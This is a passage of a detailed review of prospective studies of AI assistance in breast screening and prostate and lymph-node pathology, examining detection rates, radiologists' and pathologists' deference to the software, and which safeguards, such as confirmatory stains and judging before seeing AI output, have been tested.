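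*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. Jessie Gommers had also led the more encouraging of the two eye-tracking experiments with radiologists. The cancer counts in the table come from *AI-supported breast cancer screening* and *AI support in breast cancer screening*, two announcements by Lund University, which ran the trial.

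| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate in the AI group was 1.29 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% interval from 1.09 to 1.51, which is strong evidence of an increase. Only seven more women in the AI group had a false alarm.

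Reading workload fell by 44%, almost entirely because of the design. If nine in ten examinations need one radiologist and the rest need two, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer.

### Why the 12% fall is not established

Gommers and colleagues designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Researchers choose this design when the new method has another advantage, here saving radiologists' time, and they would accept it if it did about as well as the old one.

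MASAI's non-inferiority margin was a 20% increase in the interval cancer rate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.20, so the researchers could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the trial met its target.

A ratio of 0.88 is a 12% reduction, which many reports presented as a benefit of AI. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), for example, states that AI-assisted screening achieved a 12% reduction. But the same interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as 82 against 93 would still occur about four times in ten. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

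By a rough calculation, a trial would need more than half a million women to have a 50% chance of confirming a real fall of 12%. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 against 59, but Gommers and colleagues report this only as a description. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it comes from finding more cancers at screening and would have occurred even if no fewer women had been diagnosed in the following two years. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, that is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as many as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

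Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have gone unnoticed until the next screening round or later, and finding a cancer one round earlier can help a woman considerably. Some might never have caused harm, and treating those does harm. Radiologists in the AI group found 68 early, in situ cancers, compared with 45 in the other group. Sánchez points out that the trial was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

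None of these doubts undermines the main finding that one radiologist with the software, or two for the riskiest tenth of women, did at least about as well as two radiologists without it.

### Different roles for the radiologist

Other large studies gave the radiologist a different role, which matters more for control than the differences in their results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, pooled the detection rates from MASAI and two of these studies and found a ratio of 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55). The reviewers advise against using that figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

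| Study | When the radiologist sees the AI's output | Who decides on recall |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | While reading | One or two radiologists, depending on the score |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | After reading, if someone or the AI has flagged the case | Radiologists in a joint discussion |
| PRAIM, Germany | A "normal" tag before reading; a warning only after the radiologist has cleared the case | Radiologists in a joint discussion |
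| AI-STREAM, South Korea | After recording a first decision | One radiologist |

### ScreenTrustCAD: an independent reader

At Capio St Göran's Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI tool made by Lunit each read the mammograms of about 55,500 women. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see the AI's results while reading, so they could not defer to them at that stage. If any of the three flagged a case, radiologists discussed it together and decided whether to recall the woman.

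Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out afterwards how many cancers each combination would have found. Two radiologists would have found 250, one radiologist and the AI 261, the AI alone 246, and all three together 269, according to Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023). Lunit paid for part of the study. Healthcare in Europe puts the number of women recalled at 1,629 for two radiologists, 1,556 for one radiologist and the AI, and 861 for the AI alone.

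Radiologists had already discussed the AI's flags and rejected most of them, so the last figure does not mean that the AI by itself would have recalled only 861 women. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that discussion led to a recall in 14.2% of cases flagged by one radiologist alone and 4.6% of cases flagged by the AI alone. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist alone had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI alone.

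The hospital recalled about 142 women and found five cancers per 1,000 flags from a single radiologist, compared with about 46 women and ten cancers per 1,000 flags from the AI alone. The researchers suspect that radiologists gave the AI's opinion less weight than a colleague's. The radiologists who read chest X-rays for Agarwal and colleagues similarly gave an AI's opinion less weight than their own.

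They also offer a more innocent explanation, that the AI flags signs people find hard to see. Radiologists who recall only the women in whom they can see something suspicious will recall few women and be right more often. Whether these radiologists were too sceptical depends on how many of the other 954 women had cancer, which has to be determined from interval cancers. Either way, they were exercising the control that the claim about narrow tools assumes, though some patients may have been diagnosed later as a result.

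In June 2023, the hospital replaced one of its two readers with the AI. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports that the share of examinations flagged for discussion then rose from 7.4% to 8.7%, while the share of women recalled fell from 2.8% to 2.5%. It also reports that cancer detection rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per 1,000 women, but dividing the article's count of cancers by its count of women gives about 5.7 before and 5.8 after, so detection may hardly have changed.

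The remaining radiologist still reads without access to the AI, so every case gets an independent human opinion. The researchers say the joint discussions have become more important. Whether a cancer flagged only by the AI is caught now depends entirely on that discussion, and only the one radiologist can flag a cancer that the AI misses.

### PRAIM: radiologists choose

The German study PRAIM was much larger and had no random assignment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use a viewer with AI. If at least one of them used it, the woman counted in the AI group. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the tool.

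The tool tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal" in the worklist. It also had a feature that Eisemann and colleagues call the safety net, for the examinations it rated highly suspicious, about 1.5% of the total. If the radiologist cleared one of these, the tool then showed a warning and the suspicious region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion.

The statistically adjusted cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the other, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same.

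The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists used the AI viewer to go quickly through the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This left more women with cancer in the group without AI. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the unadjusted recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method by estimating the effect of an imaginary tool that did nothing. They got 0.8%, close to the correct answer of zero, but the interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so the test could not exclude a sizeable bias.

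When the safety net contradicted radiologists, they accepted 1,077 of its 2,233 warnings and rejected 1,156. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were correct, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to use later diagnoses to find out whether radiologists are usually right when they overrule the tool.

PRAIM also provides rare evidence on how readers act when an AI tool tags a mammogram as normal. The AI scored every woman's mammogram, including those that both radiologists read without the AI viewer, so the cancers it wrongly tagged as normal can be counted in both groups.

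| Mammograms tagged as normal | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a joint discussion | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

In the last row, radiologists who used the AI viewer found barely half as many of the cancers that the tool had tagged as normal, which is what deference would produce. The two rows above it are evidence against deference. Radiologists questioned the tag just as often with the AI viewer as without it, so they were evidently still looking at the images.

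A gap this large in the number of cancers found would occur by chance about one time in 20. The radiologists also switched between viewers, which may explain the gap. If a radiologist opened a "normal" examination, saw something worrying and moved to the other viewer, that cancer would have been counted in the other group. The figures are a reason to look further, but they do not establish that any radiologist deferred to the AI.

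Even if deference caused the whole gap, the harm was small compared with the benefit. At the rate in the right-hand column, radiologists would have found 36 cancers among the tagged examinations, 16 more than the 20 they did find. The safety net led to 204 diagnoses, though the second reader might have caught some of those anyway.

### AI-STREAM: a recorded first opinion

South Korea's screening programme uses one reader per mammogram, so no second reader can catch a mistake. In AI-STREAM, breast radiologists with more than ten years' experience read each mammogram alone and recorded a decision. The software then displayed its marks automatically, and they decided again. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results for 24,543 women.

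The radiologists found 123 cancers before seeing the AI's marks and 140 after, while the number of women they would have recalled barely changed, from 1,100 to 1,113. The AI alone would have found 128 cancers and recalled 1,535 women, so the radiologists dismissed many of its marks and still found more cancers than either did alone. A second read is supposed to work this way, and the result is much better than that of the older software, which American clinics used similarly without finding more cancers.

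General radiologists, who read the same mammograms in a simulation that did not affect patients, gained more from the help. The number of cancers they found rose from 95 to 120, about as many as the specialists had found unaided, but their recall rate also rose, from 6.3% to 6.9%.

Since the same radiologist judged the same woman twice, differences between patients or readers cannot explain the gains. But the first decision may not be a fair sample of unaided work. Radiologists who know that the software's marks will appear in a moment may be less thorough, which would lower the unaided figure and exaggerate the benefit. They may also take extra care because they know that researchers are recording the first decision, which would raise the figure and understate the benefit. Having them read some mammograms with no AI to follow would have shown which of these happened.

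The Korean researchers have not yet reported interval cancers. According to *The AI-STREAM Study*, they expect to do so after 2026, once they can link their data to the national cancer register.

### Single readers in American clinics

Two reports from the United States in 2026 had less consistent results. At Johns Hopkins Medicine in Baltimore, researchers compared 21,630 women screened in 2022 and 2023, before the clinics had AI, with 24,520 screened in 2024 and 2025, when radiologists were using a version of Transpara. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* that detection rose from 6.7 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate from 12.3% to 12.8%. Neither change was statistically significant.

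The study was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. A rough calculation from the counts gives an interval from a loss of about 16% to a gain of about 30%, which just includes the increase in MASAI. Still, the tool may add less in American practice than in Sweden, because American radiologists already recall about six times as many women and so may leave fewer cancers for software to find.

Radiologists also kept looking for cancer in the 61% of women whom the tool rated as low risk. They recalled 8.5% of these women, about 1,280, and found eight cancers. They found another seven cancers in places that the tool had not marked. In all, they found 15 of 171 cancers without its help, which they could not have done if they had deferred to it completely. The number of unmarked cancers they missed is unknown. If they had relied on the low ratings, they would have recalled hundreds fewer healthy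 women but missed up to eight women with cancer.

The other study found a clear gain for general radiologists but not for breast specialists. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes its results for 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists using a tool made by DeepHealth. With AI, the general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 women, close to the specialists' 4.76 with AI. Their recall rate also rose, from 9.1% to 10.4%. The specialists' detection rate did not change significantly.

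The whole gain cannot be credited to the software. If a radiologist cleared a woman whose mammogram the AI had flagged as suspicious, a breast specialist reviewed the case. General radiologists therefore had help from both the software and a specialist, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. They add that knowing about the extra review may have changed which women radiologists recalled. The lead author works for DeepHealth, and the study has no data on interval cancers.

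AI-STREAM also found larger gains for less specialised readers. This suggests that the tools mostly supply something specialists already have, so the readers who benefit most may also be the least able to tell when the tool is wrong. However, Yu and colleagues found no reliable link between radiologists' skill and their benefit from AI on chest X-rays.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

Newer studies go further by taking radiologists out of part of the work. In a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, AI cleared low-risk examinations without a human reader, which reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the strategy raised both the detection rate and the recall rate by about 15%.

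PRAIM shows why screening programmes might want to leave examinations tagged as normal unread. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, the gain in detection would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and the recall rate would have fallen by 15%. The examinations made up more than half of all mammograms, and having radiologists read them found 20 more cancers and led to about 1,900 more recalls.

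On those numbers, a manager could reasonably conclude that the human check is not worth its cost, provided the tool stays as good as it was. The people reading "normal" examinations are among the few who might notice if it got worse, so a programme that drops them needs another check, such as regular audits of a sample of cleared mammograms.

Results from routine use are also favourable so far. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites figures from Denmark, where cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% after AI was introduced. Like Fenton's study of the older software, this is only a before-and-after comparison.

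### Deference inside a good result

Together, these studies are the strongest evidence that deference has not cancelled the benefit of AI in breast screening. In ordinary screening, unlike in the reading experiments, the tools are right often enough that programmes find as many cancers with them as without them, or more.

However, radiologists can defer heavily to a tool and still have high overall sensitivity, as the earlier formula for a reader and a tool shows. Suppose a tool flags 90% of cancers. One radiologist finds 80.5% of cancers, whether or not the tool flags them. Another finds 85% of the flagged cancers but only 40% of the others. Both have the same overall sensitivity as the AI group in MASAI, because 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.805. If the tool's sensitivity then fell to 60%, the first radiologist would still find 80.5% of cancers, but the second would find 67%, a smaller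 share than the Swedish radiologists found without a tool.

The MASAI researchers can do better than this, because they can look at cancers that the tool scored low. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) that they are running the same AI on the control group's mammograms. Because women were assigned at random, those with low scores should have had about the same number of cancers in both groups. If radiologists who saw the scores found clearly fewer of these cancers than those who didn't, the scores may have made them less careful.

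That comparison will be harder to interpret for low-scoring mammograms, which had one reader in the AI group and two in the other, so a shortfall could come from having one fewer reader. High-scoring mammograms had two readers in both groups and will give a clearer answer, but only about cancers that the tool rated as likely. Lång's team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original images.

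### Skill, worse tools and later years

None of these studies tested whether radiologists read less well on their own after working with AI. MASAI might still offer some evidence, because its 16 radiologists apparently read for both groups and so kept reading without AI throughout the trial. If using the tool had weakened their skill, detection in the group without AI should have declined over the 20 months. Such a decline would also make the tool look better than it is, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest may have happened in trials of colonoscopy. If radiologists had instead learned from the tool, the trial would have understated its benefit. Comparing the early and late months in the group without AI would be an easy first test, though with only 262 cancers in that group it could detect only a large change.

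Testing what happens when a tool gets worse would be harder, since no ethics committee would let researchers secretly degrade a tool that doctors use on patients. The developers updated PRAIM's AI models three times during the study, but Eisemann and colleagues do not analyse how radiologists responded to each version.

Lång told Lund University that screening programmes face "a rather low bar to get started", since they mainly have to connect the software to existing systems. Experience in Scotland and Switzerland, where scores changed with the X-ray machine, suggests that this is too optimistic. So does a British study of Google's mammography AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. When the researchers connected the AI to live systems at 12 sites, its results on 9,266 cases had shifted so much that they had to reset its threshold.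 The AI did not influence care, so the shift harmed no patients, but the study also did not show whether radiologists would have noticed it.

The studies are also short compared with a radiologist's career. MASAI covered one screening round, and Eisemann and colleagues describe their data as coming from a learning phase, after which radiologists may use the tool differently. They may stop checking a "normal" tag that has been right thousands of times. In MASAI's early analysis, radiologists had to read about 5,000 mammograms with scores from 1 to 7 to find one cancer, so paying close attention to these mammograms was rarely rewarded.

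Over the same years, a programme may lose the ability to do without the tool even if each of its radiologists keeps their skill. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year needs 200,000 readings with two readers, but about 110,000 under MASAI's arrangement. If the tool then failed or had to be withdrawn, radiologists would have to do about 90,000 more readings a year to restore double reading, an increase of about 80%. A programme that had adopted AI because it was short of radiologists would be unlikely to have enough of them to do this.

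## Prospective studies in pathology laboratories

A pathology laboratory can often check a doubtful diagnosis within a day, whereas a breast screening programme may wait two years to learn that its readers missed a cancer. Pathologists first examine slides with a routine stain that shows the shape and arrangement of cells. If they are unsure, they can order a confirmatory stain, immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to pick out particular proteins. In the prostate, this stain usually targets a layer of basal cells that surrounds healthy glands and disappears in cancer, as Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*.

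The stain matters for control because it supplies evidence that the routine slide does not. The pathologist and the AI tool both use that slide, so the same misleading pattern can mislead both. The stain can also mislead, since some harmless glands lack basal cells and a few cancers appear to have them, but the pathologist's trust in the tool does not affect how the tissue takes up the stain.

### Three English hospitals

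The Articulate Pro study tested commercial software called Paige Prostate on real patients' biopsies at NHS trusts in Oxford, Bristol and Coventry. According to *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, the study ran for about two years from June 2022 and involved 11 specialist pathologists. The software labels each slide as suspicious or not, marks the most suspicious spot, and gives any cancer a grade from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. The software's maker helped design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data.

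| Phase | How the pathologists worked | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without AI | 564 |
| 2 | Pilot of the second read | 59 |
| 3 | Second read: they locked in a report, then saw the AI's output | 386 |
| 4 | Concurrent read: they could see the AI's output from the start | 604 |

Only two of the hospitals completed the third phase, in which pathologists had to resolve most disagreements with the AI by ordering a stain or asking a colleague before issuing a report. They reviewed 158 of the 386 cases this way, a few by choice, and changed 21 reports (5.4% of all cases). The original diagnosis stood in about six out of seven reviews.

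Disagreement with the AI prompted these pathologists to look again, but they reached their own conclusions instead of copying its answer. Nineteen of the 21 changes were to a cancer's grade, and the final grade matched the AI's in only nine of those 19. In two cases, the pathologist had first chosen grade 3, the AI's answer was grade 4, and the final report gave grade 2.

But pathologists often disagree about grades, so a second look can change a grade without any AI. To find out how many of the 21 changes were due to the AI, the researchers would have had to send some cases for review at random. The colleagues who gave second opinions could also see both earlier answers, so their opinions were not independent.

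Panels of hospital doctors judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected treatment. Three of the five were changes of grade, one of which allowed doctors to offer a man monitoring instead of immediate treatment, though he chose treatment. In the other two cases, the pathologist had intended to report the biopsy as benign. One of these men had a low-grade cancer, and the other had a suspicious area that pathologists could not classify with certainty.

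### A threshold that moved

The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) reports that the technology identified suspicious areas "that were difficult to spot". But in the case of the low-grade cancer, the pathologist had already spotted the area. It was tiny and looked more likely to be benign, but the pathologist was considering a confirmatory stain. The pathologist locked in a benign report without ordering the stain, knowing that the AI's output would come next and expecting it to flag the area. The AI did flag it, the review found cancer, and the hospital offered the man monitoring.

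The study counts this as a report that AI improved. But according to the study, the pathologist would have requested the stain if no AI check had been coming. The AI may therefore have corrected an error that would not have occurred without it.

The case also shows a weakness in the second read, because the tool influenced the first judgement before the pathologist had seen any output. If the AI had not flagged the area, the man would probably have received a benign report, even though the pathologist had noticed the cancer and could have confirmed it. The South Korean screening trial could not rule out a similar effect, because its radiologists also knew that they would see the software's marks afterwards.

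This is one anecdote, known only because the pathologist described it. The prospect of an AI check may make other pathologists more careful. Pathologists at one hospital classed 9.2% of biopsies as suspicious but inconclusive during the second-read phase, compared with 6.0% before AI and 3.9% with concurrent reading. The researchers suggest that the higher rate may be due to chance, or that pathologists were overthinking cases to avoid the AI finding something they had missed.

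### Lymph nodes in Utrecht

An earlier Dutch trial, CONFIDENT-B, used confirmatory stains much more fully. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) covers 190 specimens of sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that a spreading breast cancer is likely to reach. Pathologists in Utrecht alternated between two weeks with AI and two weeks without it. The software outlined suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow, from most to least likely to be cancer.

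Whenever a pathologist, working with or without AI, found no cancer on the routine slides, the laboratory stained the tissue. This let the researchers count cancers that both the pathologist and the software had missed.

| Size of the metastasis | Pathologists found, without AI | Pathologists found, with AI | Software outlined, across both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 mm | 12 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 17 of 17 |
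| Under 2 mm (micrometastases) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 23 of 24 (95.8%) |
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 18 |

The rise from 50% to 80% is encouraging, but it rests on 24 micrometastases, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The trial was also not randomised, and its groups differed. In the group without AI, 38% of specimens contained cancer, compared with 25% in the AI group, and the group without AI had 13 of the 17 largest metastases. The trial's main measure was the share of metastases that pathologists found only with the stain, which was 44% without AI and 40% with it. This difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the size of the metastases.

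The unaided pathologists may also be able to find more than half of the micrometastases. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists might search the routine slides more carefully if they did not know that a stain would follow every negative result. This is the same kind of effect as in the English case, but here the expected backup is the stain.

The software's 95.8% is not directly comparable with the pathologists' figures. The researchers counted a metastasis as found if the software outlined it in any colour, and the software drew an average of about ten outlines per slide. Most surrounded harmless structures such as blood vessels, so someone still had to decide which ones contained cancer.

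Pathologists using the AI missed two of the ten micrometastases in their group. The software also missed one of these, which was in heat-damaged tissue. It had partly outlined the other in yellow and orange, which indicate low suspicion. The researchers assume that the pathologist did not review those outlines, but the participating pathologists said that they checked every outline unless they had already found an obvious metastasis. The pathologist may therefore have looked at the right cells and dismissed them.

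This error was the opposite of deference, since following the software would have prevented it. But the software may have contributed to the error by outlining so much harmless tissue. Alberdi and colleagues made a similar argument about false marks on mammograms. The confirmatory stain revealed both missed micrometastases.

### What fewer stains remove

Across the whole Utrecht trial, pathologists found 25 of the 59 metastases only because of the stain. Fifteen of these were isolated tumour cells, which usually do not change treatment, but nine were micrometastases and one was larger. Finding them took 1,335 stains at about €25 each. Laboratories therefore have good reason to want fewer stains, although keeping some is in patients' interest.

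In Articulate Pro, pathologists ordered far fewer stains once they could see the AI's output from the start. The share of cases with a stain request fell from 38.9% to 24.1% at the first hospital, from 25.7% to 14.0% at the second and from 40.0% to 20.7% at the third. This was a before-and-after comparison, but similar falls at three hospitals are unlikely to be a coincidence. Reports were also ready about 30 hours sooner at one hospital, with no significant change at the others.

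Many of the missing stains were probably unnecessary. Blilie and colleagues collected slides that pathologists at three laboratories had chosen to stain, and between 40% and 59% of them were benign. The proportion of English patients diagnosed with cancer also did not fall after AI arrived, so the hospitals probably did not start missing many cancers. But nobody later stained the cases that pathologists had decided not to stain, so a few extra missed cancers could have gone unnoticed.

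The reduction in confirmatory staining also weakens the argument that the tool is safe. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, analysed what could go wrong with the same software at one of these hospitals. They listed confirmatory staining as a safeguard against both missed cancers and false alarms, but the software then seems to have led pathologists to use it less. The other safeguards against missed cancers include testing the software, training its users and instructing pathologists to make the final decision. The training and instruction work only if the pathologist still has doubts when the software has found nothing.

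The pathologists did not seem to expect this change, as only one of eight agreed in the final survey that AI might reduce stain requests. All eight agreed that the AI did not generally miss suspicious areas, and they ranked its support for a benign diagnosis as its most useful function. A comment in The Pathologist warns that today's scepticism about AI may turn into overconfidence as workloads grow.

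In a related survey, *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, 122 of 130 patients were comfortable with AI assistance as long as a pathologist remained responsible for the report. A pathologist can meet that condition and still order fewer of the tests that would reveal a mistake.

A second Utrecht trial, CONFIDENT-P, tested the Paige software on prostate biopsies from 82 patients. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, reported that pathologists with AI were 45% less likely to use stains for each patient in whom they found cancer. But pathologists without AI examined stained slides alongside the routine ones, whereas those with AI started with the routine slides and requested stains only as needed. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from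 letting pathologists choose when to use stains. A third group with that choice but no AI would have shown how much.

The laboratory still stained every slide that an AI-assisted pathologist considered negative, so it kept the check on missed cancers but relaxed the check on mistaken diagnoses of cancer. Pathologists reported being confident or highly confident in 80% of their diagnoses with AI and 56% without it, although those with AI used fewer stains.

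*Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a scoping review, cites this trial as evidence that AI can reduce staining while maintaining diagnostic safety. That conclusion holds for laboratories that continue to stain all negative slides, but the trial did not test what happens when they stop.

Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose going further with lymph nodes. When a pathologist using AI finds no cancer, the laboratory would stain the tissue only if the patient had treatment such as chemotherapy before surgery, because isolated tumour cells matter for those patients. They point out that the software missed only one micrometastasis, in damaged tissue, and that even stained sections sample only a small part of each node. They accept that the policy would eventually miss some metastases that matter.

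This proposal relies on the software's record, but the pathologist makes the diagnosis. Pathologists using the software missed two of ten micrometastases, and only the stain revealed the misses. Without the stain, the laboratory would save money but lose its best way to find out whether such misses had become more common.

Blilie and colleagues tested a different AI on 510 prostate slides for which pathologists had needed stains. At its default threshold, it classed 22 of the 250 slides with cancer as benign, including three with high-grade cancer. When the researchers set it to recommend a stain for any slide with more than a 1% probability of cancer, it missed none of the slides with cancer, and laboratories could have avoided 21% to 44% of the stains. This is promising, but no misses in 250 slides is compatible with a true miss rate of about 1%. A new scanner could also shift the AI's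 scores.

A pathologist then re-examined the 22 slides, mixed with others, without knowing the AI's answers, and recommended stains for 20 of them. An independent pathologist would therefore have caught nearly all of these errors. But Blilie and colleagues want the AI to reassure pathologists who have only slight doubts, so they can skip the stain. If the AI is wrong, its reassurance removes the doubt that would have led to the correct diagnosis.

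### When the final diagnosis includes the AI's opinion

According to *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, from the Utrecht group, staining all negative cases provides a reference diagnosis for detecting tumours, but there is no established equivalent for grading them. In Articulate Pro, the reference was the final report, which pathologists wrote after seeing the AI's output. The same problem arises when hospitals judge a tool by reports it has influenced.

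The two hospitals that completed both AI phases show how much the tool's measured accuracy can depend on how pathologists use it.

| Compared with the final report | Second read | Concurrent read |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous or suspicious cases that the AI did not flag | 11 of 321 (3.4%) | 2 of 392 (0.5%) |
| Benign cases that the AI flagged | 22 of 65 (34%) | 13 of 101 (13%) |

The AI appears to have become much more accurate, although the paper lists only one version of the software. By a rough calculation, each of these differences would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

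Deference would produce this pattern, because the pathologists' reports would agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. But the AI may instead have helped them resolve uncertain cases correctly. Nine of the 11 unflagged cases in the second-read phase were suspicious but inconclusive, a category with vague criteria that pathologists may have overused in that phase. The researchers mainly attribute the difference in false alarms to the small number of benign cases. They had no panel of experts to settle the diagnoses independently, so we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

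The second-read figures would probably also leave out any cancer that both the pathologist and the AI missed, because pathologists had to investigate further only when they and the AI disagreed. For the same reason, the study could not measure how often pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis. Rosbach and colleagues could put this at 7% of all assisted estimates because they had reference answers. Staining a random sample of the biopsies that both the pathologist and the AI had cleared would have revealed at least some of the shared errors.

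The later Dutch study *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026) instead used the pathologist's own diagnosis before seeing the AI's as its reference, which kept the AI's influence out of the standard. Three specialists at two hospitals assessed biopsies from 130 patients. With AI, they changed the grade in 30 of 182 samples with cancer (16.5%), and 11 of those changes were between grades 1 and 2, which can affect treatment. The pathologists became more confident in their grades, although this reference cannot show whether a change corrected an error or introduced one.

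In England, pathologists changed the grade in only about 6% of patients with cancer during the second-read phase. The comparison is rough because the Dutch researchers counted samples and the English ones counted patients. The English pathologists also had to get most disagreements reviewed before issuing a report, which may have prevented some changes that a pathologist working alone with the AI would have made.

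A confirmatory stain cannot settle these disagreements, because it helps show whether a gland is cancerous, not how aggressive the cancer is. Researchers could compare the biopsy grade with the whole prostate in patients who later have it removed, or follow patients for years to see whose cancer spreads. Articulate Pro did neither, and at least two of its three hospitals have since adopted AI-assisted diagnosis as routine.

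## Which safeguards have been tested

Researchers and regulators have proposed many safeguards to protect patients when a tool in routine use at a clinic or laboratory is wrong, but they have tested few of them. Most of the tests concern whether readers notice errors.

| Condition of control | Proposed safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The person notices wrong output | Judging before seeing the AI's output | Experiments and trials with mixed results |
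| | Explanations of the output | Experiments with conflicting results |
| | Lower thresholds, so that the tool misses less | Inference from experiments that used one threshold |
| The person can decide well without the tool | Scheduled work without AI | Indirect evidence from colonoscopy |
| | Regular reading tests | Routine in UK breast screening, but not as a test for skill lost to AI |
| | Training about AI's errors | Little evidence, mostly discouraging |
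| The person knows how the tool now performs | Version checks | Successful comparisons on stored images |
| | Random audits and stop rules | Mostly proposals |
| The person has time and authority to overrule | Legal duties and a named responsible person | Mostly argument, with little measurement |

### Judging before seeing the output

In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026), Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested how well a second read protects a doctor's judgement. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with a BI-RADS category recommended by the AI, and then with both the category and a heatmap showing which parts of the image most influenced the software. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations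 by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports how often the radiologists followed the altered recommendations.

| Altered recommendations that misled the radiologists | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw the AI first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Radiologist judged first | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Having radiologists judge a case before seeing the AI's answer made almost no difference. This safeguard may even have looked more effective than it was, because radiologists who judged first were counted as misled only if they gave up a correct answer. If their first answer was correct in, say, 150 of the 180 cases, they gave up about 41% of those answers.

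Doctors also abandoned correct first answers after seeing a large language model's answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors in dermatology answer questions, then showed them the model's answer with its sources. In 48 cases, the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the doctor gave up the correct answer. Overall, the doctors corrected far more mistakes than they introduced, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

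The English pathologists in Articulate Pro kept their original diagnosis more often, in about six of seven reviews, but they usually had a stain or a colleague's opinion to consider as well as the AI's. Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may therefore protect patients mainly when a disagreement leads to new evidence.

### Explanations

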